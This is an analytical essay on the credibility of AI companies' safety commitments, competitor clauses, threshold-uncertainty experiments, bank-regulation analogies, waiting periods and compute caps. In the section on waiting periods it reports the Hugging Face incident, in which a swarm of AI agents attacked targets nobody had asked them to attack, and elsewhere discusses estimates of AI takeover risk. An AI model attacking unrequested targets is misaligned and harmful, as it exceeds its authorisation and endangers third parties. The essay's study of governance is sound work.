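Stalin also thought the Americans were disinclined to intervene, and the speech can't have weakened that impression. But he was misled mostly by a correct reading of American policy at the time, which Truman changed when the invasion came. In the terms of the survey experiment, Truman "backed in", and most Americans approved at first. They seem to have accepted that the invasion was new information.

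### Whether one unenforced line weakens the next

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Senator John McCain and others blamed American weakness, including Obama's failure to bomb Syria. On this view, a government that backs down once invites challenges elsewhere. Leaders have gone to war partly because they believed this.

The political scientist Daryl Press studied the decisions of Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers during the Cold War. He found no sign that they predicted what their opponents would do from whether those opponents had backed down before. They looked at the balance of power and at how much the other side cared about the issue. On this view, Russia took Crimea because it was nearby, full of Russian bases and easy to take. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when the American president was George W. Bush, who had shown he was willing to use force.

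Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo think this research focused on the wrong stage of a dispute. By the time leaders are arguing about a crisis, they have already factored an opponent's past conduct into their view of its interests, so they needn't mention it. Reputation should matter earlier, when leaders choose whom to challenge. Before Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, for instance, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for colonial possessions.

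They tested this on military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They found that a country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years, after allowing for power, distance, alliances and how often the country got into disputes. When they left out the country that had won the concession, the increase fell to about 60 per cent. A change of leader made no clear difference. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect, if any, on territorial challenges.

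This is good evidence that backing down has consequences, but not that every red line must be enforced. Most of the disputes did not involve a declared line, and countries that yield may be weak in ways that don't appear in the data. A challenge from any particular country is also rare in any one year, so doubling the chance leaves it low. And a good reputation may not be enough. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, wrote that Saddam Hussein fully believed before the 2003 invasion that the Americans would attack, and chose to resist anyway.

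Press is probably right that an opponent learns less from a single retreat than from its own estimate of power and interests, but a retreat can still damage credibility. The damage seems greatest when the next dispute resembles the last. For a company, that would mean that breaking a safety promise mainly makes its later safety promises less credible. Customers who depend on its models wouldn't necessarily become less confident that the models will work.

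### Who a company's audience is

Voters can remove a president. A company's audiences have weaker and more varied powers, and many of them never wanted the promise kept.

Employees come closest to the audience in Fearon's theory. They know more than outsiders, their skills are scarce, and some of them joined because of the company's commitments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, a leading researcher who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and soon joined Anthropic, a rival. OpenAI drew considerable public criticism, but it dissolved the team and kept growing. Such departures may even make the next promise easier to break, because the employees who remain are less likely to object.

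If a company crosses its red line, job candidates can punish it by working elsewhere, which is easier than resigning. But they have to know about the broken promise and have somewhere better to go. If every leading developer has loosened its commitments, a candidate who wants to work on the most capable models has few ways to penalise any of them.

Customers resemble the British public during Suez. Most buy a model because it is useful, and a pause would deprive them of a better one. A company that drops its promise to pause gives them the policy they would have chosen, so they seem to have little reason to punish it. They would react differently if it broke a promise to keep their data private. Businesses that would be liable for a model's mistakes, or that have safety terms in their contracts, have more reason to care about the promise to pause.

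Officials have more power than any of these groups, but have seldom used it to enforce a voluntary promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing its safety results at the same time. Google disputed this and suffered no obvious consequence. The same year, xAI missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework by about three months. The precise deadline made the breach easy to notice, but xAI faced little beyond some bad publicity.

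Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 angered some of its supporters, but the company did not visibly lose customers. The experiments help to explain why. A promise to hold a model back is a promise not to act, like the president's promise to stay out of a war, and the penalty for breaking that kind of promise was about half the penalty for failing to carry out a threat. Anthropic also gave reasons, including the immaturity of the science and the conduct of its rivals. In the survey, a president who cited new information faced almost no penalty for breaking such a promise.

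The comparison is loose, because it likens members of the public judging an imaginary president to engineers deciding where to work. People in the experiment also learned that military experts agreed with the president's change, whereas Anthropic was largely vouching for itself, as its better-informed critics noticed. Some of Anthropic's reasons were not very new either, since rivals were already racing ahead when it made the promise in 2023.

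A company could make its promise harder to break by saying in advance what new information would justify abandoning it, and who outside the company would have to confirm that information. For example, a company that may drop a pause only if an independent laboratory finds that the test behind the trigger gives false alarms has fewer excuses than one that may drop it whenever circumstances change. Critics could then check whether the condition had been met, though the promise would still depend on enough of them being able to hurt the company by quitting, taking their business elsewhere or voting against it.

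## Thresholds that depend on what rival companies do

A company that keeps a demanding safety commitment may fall behind rivals that never made one. Several companies have therefore adopted competitor clauses, which let them relax their safeguards or require them to tighten them, depending on what other developers do. To apply such a clause honestly, a company has to know how dangerous its rivals' models are and how well its rivals protect them, but it usually has limited knowledge of both.

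### Why a known danger point helps rivals cooperate

Suppose all developers know exactly how capable a model must be to cause a disaster that would ruin them all. A developer that expects the others to stop just short of that point will stop too, because going further would ruin it. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes this kind of situation as a coordination game and notes that people in experiments tend to cooperate in such games, especially if they can talk and see what the others do.

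Suppose the danger point could lie anywhere in a wide range. Each further step then brings a developer a guaranteed gain and adds only a little to the chance of disaster, and most of the added risk falls on other people. The developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to go slightly further although all would do better if all held back.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in a laboratory game about climate change. Groups cooperated just as well when they didn't know how large the loss from a disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold lay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation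 to collapse.

Five hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five versions of the game. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. A player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, every player lost €15. A separate €20 ensured that nobody lost money overall. Players first announced non-binding targets for the group and pledges for themselves, then chose how many chips to buy. In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others, a computerised spinning wheel picked it afterwards from a range centred on 150.

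An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents, after the 5 cents that comes back. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, one more chip within that range cuts the chance of disaster by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer. So the chip is worth buying only if

15/W > 0.95, or W < 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg therefore predicted that groups would cooperate when the range was 10 chips wide and fail when it was 20.

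| Where the threshold lay | Value to the buyer of one more chip (cost: €0.95) | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
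| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The gap between the first two versions and the other three is far too large to be due to chance, even with only ten groups per version. Even in the widest version, each player would have gone home with €30 if all ten had cooperated by buying every chip they could, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

The calculation has the same form as the earlier one, in which a heavy penalty kept a single challenger well back from an uncertain line. Here the penalty was heavy only for the group as a whole. A player who did not contribute a chip considered only his or her own €15 loss and could ignore the €135 that the other nine would lose.

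### How far this applies to AI companies

Several features of the game made cooperation easier than it would be among AI companies. The players knew the range and the odds, whereas nobody can say with confidence what range of capabilities contains the danger point. The players all believed the disaster could happen, and each would lose the same amount if it did. They gained nothing by being ahead of the others. Only the group's total contribution mattered, so one player could give more to make up for another who gave less, but a careful AI developer can't offset the danger from a careless one's model.

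Cooperation was also harder for the students because they were anonymous and played for real only once. The leading AI companies are few, have dealt with each other for years, and can see one another's releases. This should make cooperation easier for them, but no one knows by how much.

I think the most serious limit is that the threshold in the game was a fact about the world, whereas a company chooses the threshold in its policy. A developer that writes down a precise number hasn't discovered where the danger begins, and no disaster follows automatically when a model passes that number. A shared threshold could still help rivals coordinate, but somebody would have to penalise those who crossed it. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate change. Where uncertainty is large, they want enforcement like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the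 ozone layer.

The results also suggest that better measurement of the threshold might not improve cooperation until it is very precise. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid the loss. In the model, the alternative is to raise the penalty, and a loss of €30 instead of €15 would make cooperation possible with a range of up to about 31 chips. An uncertain threshold can still help, as *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing one cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

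### The clauses one by one

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained the narrowest exception, which applied only in an "extreme emergency". A rival's speed or carelessness alone would not have qualified, and in the example that GovAI quotes, AI also had to be useful in the defence. Anthropic would have made the judgement itself, in consultation with governments, which would not necessarily have meant telling the public.

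The 2024 version could apply in conditions much closer to ordinary competition, because it covered any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would have had to judge how capable a rival's unfinished model was and how well the rival would protect it. The clause set no standard of proof for either judgment. Its disclosure terms were better, because Anthropic committed to acknowledging the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, as well as pressing the American government to act.

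OpenAI's clause, in its 2025 framework, is the most carefully drafted. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI decides what counts as rigorous. The clause may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

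Google DeepMind has no separate exception for rivals' conduct, but it has presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It can also compare its model with others already widely available when judging whether its protection is adequate. The company's own governance function makes that comparison. The framework states no standard of proof for it and, unlike OpenAI's, includes no promise to announce when the company has relied on such a comparison.

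Measuring a model's added risk against rival models that are already available is sensible for a single release, since guarding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model. Over many releases, however, it lets small increases add up, which the fixed baseline in Google DeepMind's triggers is meant to prevent. If two companies alternate releases, and each new model raises novices' success rate at some dangerous task by 5 percentage points over the other company's last model, the rate rises by 30 points in six releases.

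Anthropic's current policy works in the opposite direction from the older clauses. As GovAI points out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. Since dropping its pause commitment, it has started from a lower level and promised to do more only in three situations that it lists.

In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Without one, it must delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same kind of argument. Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary. In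 the third case, a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay development or deployment.

Neither of the first two situations covers the case people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. The second is especially hard to satisfy because of the word "all". If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only about a 41 per cent chance that all four could.

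"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic declared met in November 2026 based on forecasts, so the gap is no longer hypothetical. With OpenAI and Google DeepMind so close, clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up must be hard to find.

Anthropic judges for itself whether any of these situations exists, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. The appendix doesn't require it to announce its conclusion, but another part of the policy requires some disclosure. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because of the risks its rivals already pose, it must describe in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how this affected the decision. Anthropic may redact the public version but must disclose that it has done so.

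Any of these companies can also change its policy without invoking the clause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that Anthropic had always warned it might "revise away key commitments" if other developers did not make similar ones.

### Two companies watching each other

Suppose companies A and B have both promised to keep strong safeguards. Each promise has a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if it believes the other has relaxed its own. The table shows what A gains in each case. B's gains are the same with the roles reversed.

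| | B keeps its safeguards | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 10 | 0 |
| A relaxes | 7 | 4 |

Both would like both promises to hold. But A does badly if it keeps its promise while B does not. Let r be the chance, in A's view, that B has relaxed. A keeps its safeguards if

10(1 − r) > 7(1 − r) + 4r,

which means that r must be below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Suppose A starts with a 20 per cent suspicion. B then launches a new model surprisingly quickly. A thinks that a launch this fast would happen 80 per cent of the time if B had relaxed, and 20 per cent of the time if B had simply done good engineering. The chance that B has relaxed is now

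(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 per cent.

Suppose company A wrongly concludes that company B has relaxed its safety commitments, and relaxes its own, as its clause allows. B, which had kept its promise, sees this and relaxes too. Both companies have acted within their policies and neither has lied, but each now has good evidence that the other has relaxed. If A judges each launch separately, a B that keeps its promise still has about a two-in-three chance of appearing to break it at least once in five launches. B may also relax before A does, as soon as it thinks A is likely to suspect it.

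Suppose an inspector now has access to both companies, and misses a real relaxation 10 per cent of the time and wrongly reports one 2 per cent of the time. After the fast launch, A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B has relaxed its safeguards. A clean report on B lowers that to about 9 per cent, so A keeps its own safeguards. The clause can then allow a company to relax only after the inspector has confirmed that the other one has.

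The example generously assumes that neither company wants to relax while the other holds firm. Suppose relaxing alone were worth 12 instead of 7. Each company would then be tempted to cheat whatever it expected the other to do, so trust alone could no longer make them keep their promises. Inspection could still deter cheating if B responded to a reported breach by relaxing too, which would leave A with 4. Cheating would then be worth less to A, on average, than the 10 it gets from keeping its promise, as long as the chance of detection was above 25 per cent. But the report has to arrive before A gains much from its head start, which in AI may take only a few months.

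Anthropic's 2024 wording would probably have let a company in A's position relax its safeguards on a 50 per cent suspicion. OpenAI's should not, if "rigorously confirm" has its ordinary meaning. OpenAI's requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's also limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose both companies' safeguards score 80 out of 100, and A wrongly concludes that B's have dropped to 50. A cuts its own to 55. B could respond by cutting to 60, but A can't use the clause again, because B's safeguards are now stronger than A's. B could also have stopped the cuts at the start by contradicting A's public claim. A third developer with safeguards of 10 could still lead both companies to cut theirs much further, unless they took the condition about overall risk seriously.

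A false rumour can't trigger Anthropic's current clauses, since they only ever tighten what Anthropic does, but they have a different weakness. If every company adopted them, each would wait for strong evidence that the others had strong safeguards, and none would have a duty to go first, so ordinary doubt would be enough to keep them all at the lower level.

Thresholds that depend on rivals' actions require someone who can see into more than one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for outside evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company, and describes this as the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, so METR has people inside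 two of the main rivals.

That is much closer to the inspector in the example than anything that existed a year earlier, but it is not yet the same. The companies invited the evaluators to assess their own models and practices, and neither company's competitor clause gives any role to METR's findings about the other company. Anthropic could change this by letting an evaluator decide whether the situations in its appendix apply. The evaluator would need both companies' permission to pass on even a yes or no, and Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

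### Whether stopping alone hands over the lead

The main defence of competitor clauses is Anthropic's argument that a careful developer that stops alone lets careless ones set the pace and loses its influence on the industry. As an example of this influence, Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says this works best for the company in the lead.

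One objection is that a careful company in the lead also makes its rivals hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's approach draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain because the best current practices are still woefully inadequate, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can raise others' safety standards from second place.

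The disagreement is partly about probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a careless developer would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it won the race, and a careful one 10 per cent. If the careful developer stops, the risk is 20 per cent. If it stays in and each is equally likely to win, the risk averages 15 per cent. But if competition makes both less careful and raises both risks by more than a third, the average passes 20 per cent, and stopping would have been safer. Amodei and Mowshowitz could accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because Amodei thinks the good done by the careful developer's example outweighs the harm done by the hurry its participation causes, and Mowshowitz doesn't.

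The defence is strongest against a pause of several years and quite weak against a short one. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its six-week delay in November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else, but it hardly suggests that they expected Anthropic to lose its position over a delay of that length. Anthropic conceded in its policy that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen.

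In March 2026, GovAI argued that if no company can safely act alone, as Anthropic argues, then Anthropic should be pressing hard for rules that bind every company, and GovAI thought its efforts fell short of that. This criticism has been somewhat weaker since November, when Amodei proposed federal legislation. OpenAI has moved in the same direction with *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which supports collective action among the leading developers, with governments helping to monitor and coordinate it.

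The defence cannot justify letting the company judge when to relax its threshold. It applies only when a careless rival really is about to take the lead, not when the company merely suspects so. It also depends on the company being right that it is more careful than its rivals. Every leading developer can believe that about itself, and if they all do, each will keep developing for fear of the others.

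## Fixed numerical limits compared with case-by-case judgement

A company that believes it is careful will also tend to believe its own finding that a model is safe enough. It could rely less on that finding by committing to a numerical limit, such as waiting a fixed number of days before using a new model or using no more than a fixed share of its computing power to make models more capable. Anyone with the right records could then check whether the company kept its commitment without judging how dangerous the model is. The drawback is that the number is only a proxy for the danger and may not track it. Bank regulators and central bankers have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies.

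### Capital ratios and failing banks

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. When the capital is nearly gone, the owners have little more to lose, so they may gamble with money that the deposit insurer will have to replace if they lose it. In the 1980s American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. Their main regulator also cut its minimum capital requirement from 5 per cent to 4 in 1980 and to 3 in 1982, which made more of them look sound. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, economists at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, later estimated that the crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

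In 1991 Congress replaced part of this discretion with a rule called prompt corrective action. Regulators sort banks into five categories, mainly by their capital ratios. A bank in the third category must limit its growth and submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the restrictions tighten as the ratio falls. When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over.

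Hundreds of banks failed after 2008, and two official reviews examined the rule in 2011. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at banks that had gone through the process for lack of capital and then failed. All of them caused losses to the deposit insurance fund, and as a share of assets these were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had never gone through the process. The inspectors general of the Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve found that regulators had applied the rule properly and closed the weakest banks promptly, but that losses were still significant.

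The rule mostly stopped regulators from keeping hopeless banks open, as Congress intended, but it was triggered too late to save much money. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $6 million in capital, and its borrowers are about to default on $5 million. Until it writes off the bad loans, it reports a comfortable capital ratio of 6 per cent. Afterwards it has $1 million in capital and $95 million in loans, a ratio of about 1 per cent, and it drops into the lowest category in one step. The bank's managers have considerable influence over when the loans are written off. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised by its last reported ratios when depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, because those ratios left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds.

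Discretion did no better in the same crisis. GAO found that more than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year. Regulators saw the danger well before the ratio reflected it, but in many cases they did nothing, or acted in the last days before the bank failed or ran short of capital. GAO recommended considering extra triggers, rather than giving regulators more freedom, after finding that measures such as earnings and loan quality also predicted trouble.

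### The Bank of England's 7 per cent

In August 2013 the Bank of England wanted to reassure households and businesses that it wouldn't raise interest rates as soon as the economy began to recover. It said it did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment, then 7.8 per cent, had fallen to 7 per cent. It also listed three conditions that would cancel the guidance: a forecast of inflation at 2.5 per cent or more 18 to 24 months ahead, a loss of public confidence that inflation would stay under control, or a threat to financial stability that other regulators couldn't contain.

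The Bank's forecasts implied that unemployment would probably take about three years to reach 7 per cent, but it took a few months. Figures published in April 2014 put it at 6.9 per cent. Employers were hiring quickly even though output per worker was barely growing, and wages were rising slowly. Falling unemployment was therefore a much weaker sign of coming inflation than the Bank had assumed.

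By then the Bank had already replaced its guidance. The new guidance, announced in February 2014, set no single threshold and relied on a broad judgement of how much spare capacity the economy had. The Bank did not raise its interest rate until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3 per cent.

The Bank of England kept its promise. It had called 7 per cent unemployment a threshold for reconsidering its interest rate and had said that a rise would not follow automatically. That wording let it avoid a rise that would have made little sense in 2014, although many people had heard a simpler message and felt misled. The Bank gained no revenue from low interest rates, so it had little to gain by dropping its number. An AI company is likely to have a more self-interested motive, because dropping a limit on its own research lets it move faster.

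The bank capital ratio was late to reflect the danger, while the unemployment rate reached its threshold long before the associated action made sense. A limit on AI development could likewise be reached too late or too early.

### Waiting periods and compute caps

Amodei gave two reasons in his September essay for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next ones. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought that spending an extra year or two on making models reliably do what people intend, before they reached critical levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

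Amodei called this "pacing the frontier", also the title of an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. Amodei's November essay was more definite. One of its proposals, which relies on judgement, would stop companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. Another relies mainly on a number. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

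Anthropic is trying a 14-day delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Its length is exact, but it is triggered by a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", a phrase Anthropic will have to interpret. This ambiguity matters less than it would for a long pause, because a company loses little in 14 days and so doesn't have much reason to argue about whether a model qualifies.

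Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models remained before people lost control, and all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would add only 84 days. Häggström also objected that Anthropic would adopt the longer wait only if its competitors had to do the same.

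The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", would rather limit computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research, for example at 15 per cent. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals for an auditor to verify. In their illustration, a company that now uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for customers would move most of the compute freed by the cap to customers and some to safety.

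A cap of this kind applies from its first day, however dangerous or safe the company's models are. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this unconditional pacing, in contrast to measures that begin only when a model meets some condition. Nobody has to declare that a threshold has been crossed, so the company's reluctance to do so does not matter. The drawback is that the cap restricts the company even if its models turn out to be harmless.

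### How much time each measure would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated these measures using its own model of AI progress, mostly in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
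|---|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
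| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15 per cent compute cap from January 2027 | "Intelligence explosion" | About a year |

A waiting period before researchers can use a new model delays their work by less than its full length, because they carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work twice as fast. In a 60-day wait they do 60 days' work at the old speed instead of 120. They then need 30 days at the new speed to catch up, so the wait delays them by 30 days. If the new model were only 20 per cent faster, the delay would be 10 days. The total delay is the sum of the delays for each model, and it is largest when every model speeds up research a great deal. This favours waiting periods, because most people who support them fear fast progress, and the periods cause little delay if progress turns out to be slow.

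Delaying a training run has even less effect. Anthropic's six-week delay in November, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a training delay, did not stop its other research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of such a delay, but still expects the effect to be small because researchers keep finding better methods during the delay and can apply them all when the run begins. Other companies or governments could also steal those methods before they are used.

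The compute cap seems far more effective in the table, which compares a severe cap with fairly short waits. A company would have to cut its capabilities research by about three-quarters to get from 64 to 15 per cent. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) make a fairer comparison that includes waits of several months, and they judge caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect later. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

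All the estimates depend on the same model, so Gould and Bostock's results are not independent support for Lifland's. The estimates also depend on when powerful AI would arrive if nobody slowed down. Every forecaster in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in an AI model. His figures are medians from wide distributions.

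The AI Futures model assumes that AI rapidly improves at research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and recognising good results. This assumption matters more than any of the delays. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides the skill into spotting which small experiments will still work at full scale and telling whether a better score reflects anything useful. The second part is much harder to practise because nobody can check the answer quickly. If AI improves at it one-sixth as fast as at the first, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That is 20 months later, compared with an estimated delay of a year from the strictest measure in the table.

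The estimates are therefore more useful for ranking the measures than for predicting dates, and even the ranking could change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up, against METR's guess of about 80 per cent, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its more productive researchers more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

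(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling research labour with a better AI model raises the rate by only 46 per cent if compute stays the same. A waiting period affects only labour. Cutting research compute from 64 to 15 per cent would reduce the rate to about 52 per cent of its original level if labour were unaffected. If labour fell in proportion, as it might when AI researchers run on the same chips, the rate would fall to about 23 per cent of its original level. If Tadepalli is right, caps have a larger advantage than the AI Futures estimates imply.

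A cap set as a percentage also weakens as a company grows. ronbodkin puts the growth of computing power at about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, 15 per cent of a company's compute after about 17 months would equal 64 per cent of the compute it started with. A capital ratio has the same fault, because the number stays fixed while the amount it represents changes. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, lists a version that avoids this by limiting research to 10 per cent of what the company was spending on compute at the end of 2026.

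A year is also about the longest the United States could delay before China caught up, on the group's own figures. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether. The group adds that China would also slow down, because its companies learn so much from American models. Larsen and Dean expect the year to be too short to prevent a disaster unless governments use it to agree on something more lasting.

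### Where the computing power should go

If companies use less compute for capabilities research, they have to use more for something else. The August proposal suggested giving at least 70 per cent of compute to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research.

Gan (2026) disagrees about where the extra compute for safety should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a regulator who wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe but limits how much service customers can lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. In the main version of the model, taking the extra compute from customers, most of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered that chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumed numbers, but they give some reason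 to doubt that most of the reduction in risk must come from slowing research.

Gan also found that a company loses little by committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also makes models more capable. This is a large exception, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work, and expects regulators to have great trouble telling them apart.

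Its answer is to require companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. This replaces a hard judgement (whether some work is about safety) with an easier one (whether the company has published it). A company would gain little by secretly using this compute for capabilities research, because it would pay for the work and its competitors would share the benefit. The group would start with a floor of about 5 per cent, low enough to do no harm even if companies wasted all of it, and raise it as the rules improved. However, to keep their best methods secret, researchers might avoid using them, which would make their safety work less relevant to the most advanced models.

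### The argument over safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use. Under the approach Westover criticises, a company would have to stop development if outside auditors found its argument unconvincing, and could resume once it had answered their objections.

In August the AI Futures Project thought that a government limit on AI risk would be ideal if done well. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company was running, and the government would set a ceiling, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential disaster per month. The group thought that developing AI at full speed might carry a 75 per cent risk of AI takeover and that its ceiling could reduce this to about 40 per cent.

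A monthly ceiling is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk every month, the combined risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. If they took twice as long out of caution but stayed at the ceiling, it would reach 64 per cent. A fixed monthly limit could therefore reward companies for taking longer without lowering the total risk. A ceiling on the total risk would avoid this, but assessors would have to predict how long the dangerous period would last.

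By the end of November, Westover was arguing against relying on safety cases for now, first because they could lead companies to act too late. A model too dangerous to release is already dangerous to own if someone can steal it or the methods behind it, and an auditor who judges only its deployment may ignore that. A company that plans to stop just before the danger may also be unable to stop quickly enough, and rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. Slowing down now is more convincing because the company is already making a sacrifice.

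The second objection is that nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, even in theory. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects that companies would probably go ahead as before, but with official approval. This prediction is plausible because banking regulators saw trouble early and often did nothing. Anthropic's selective follow-up to its Opus 4.6 staff survey also suggests how an assessment can be biased without anyone lying.

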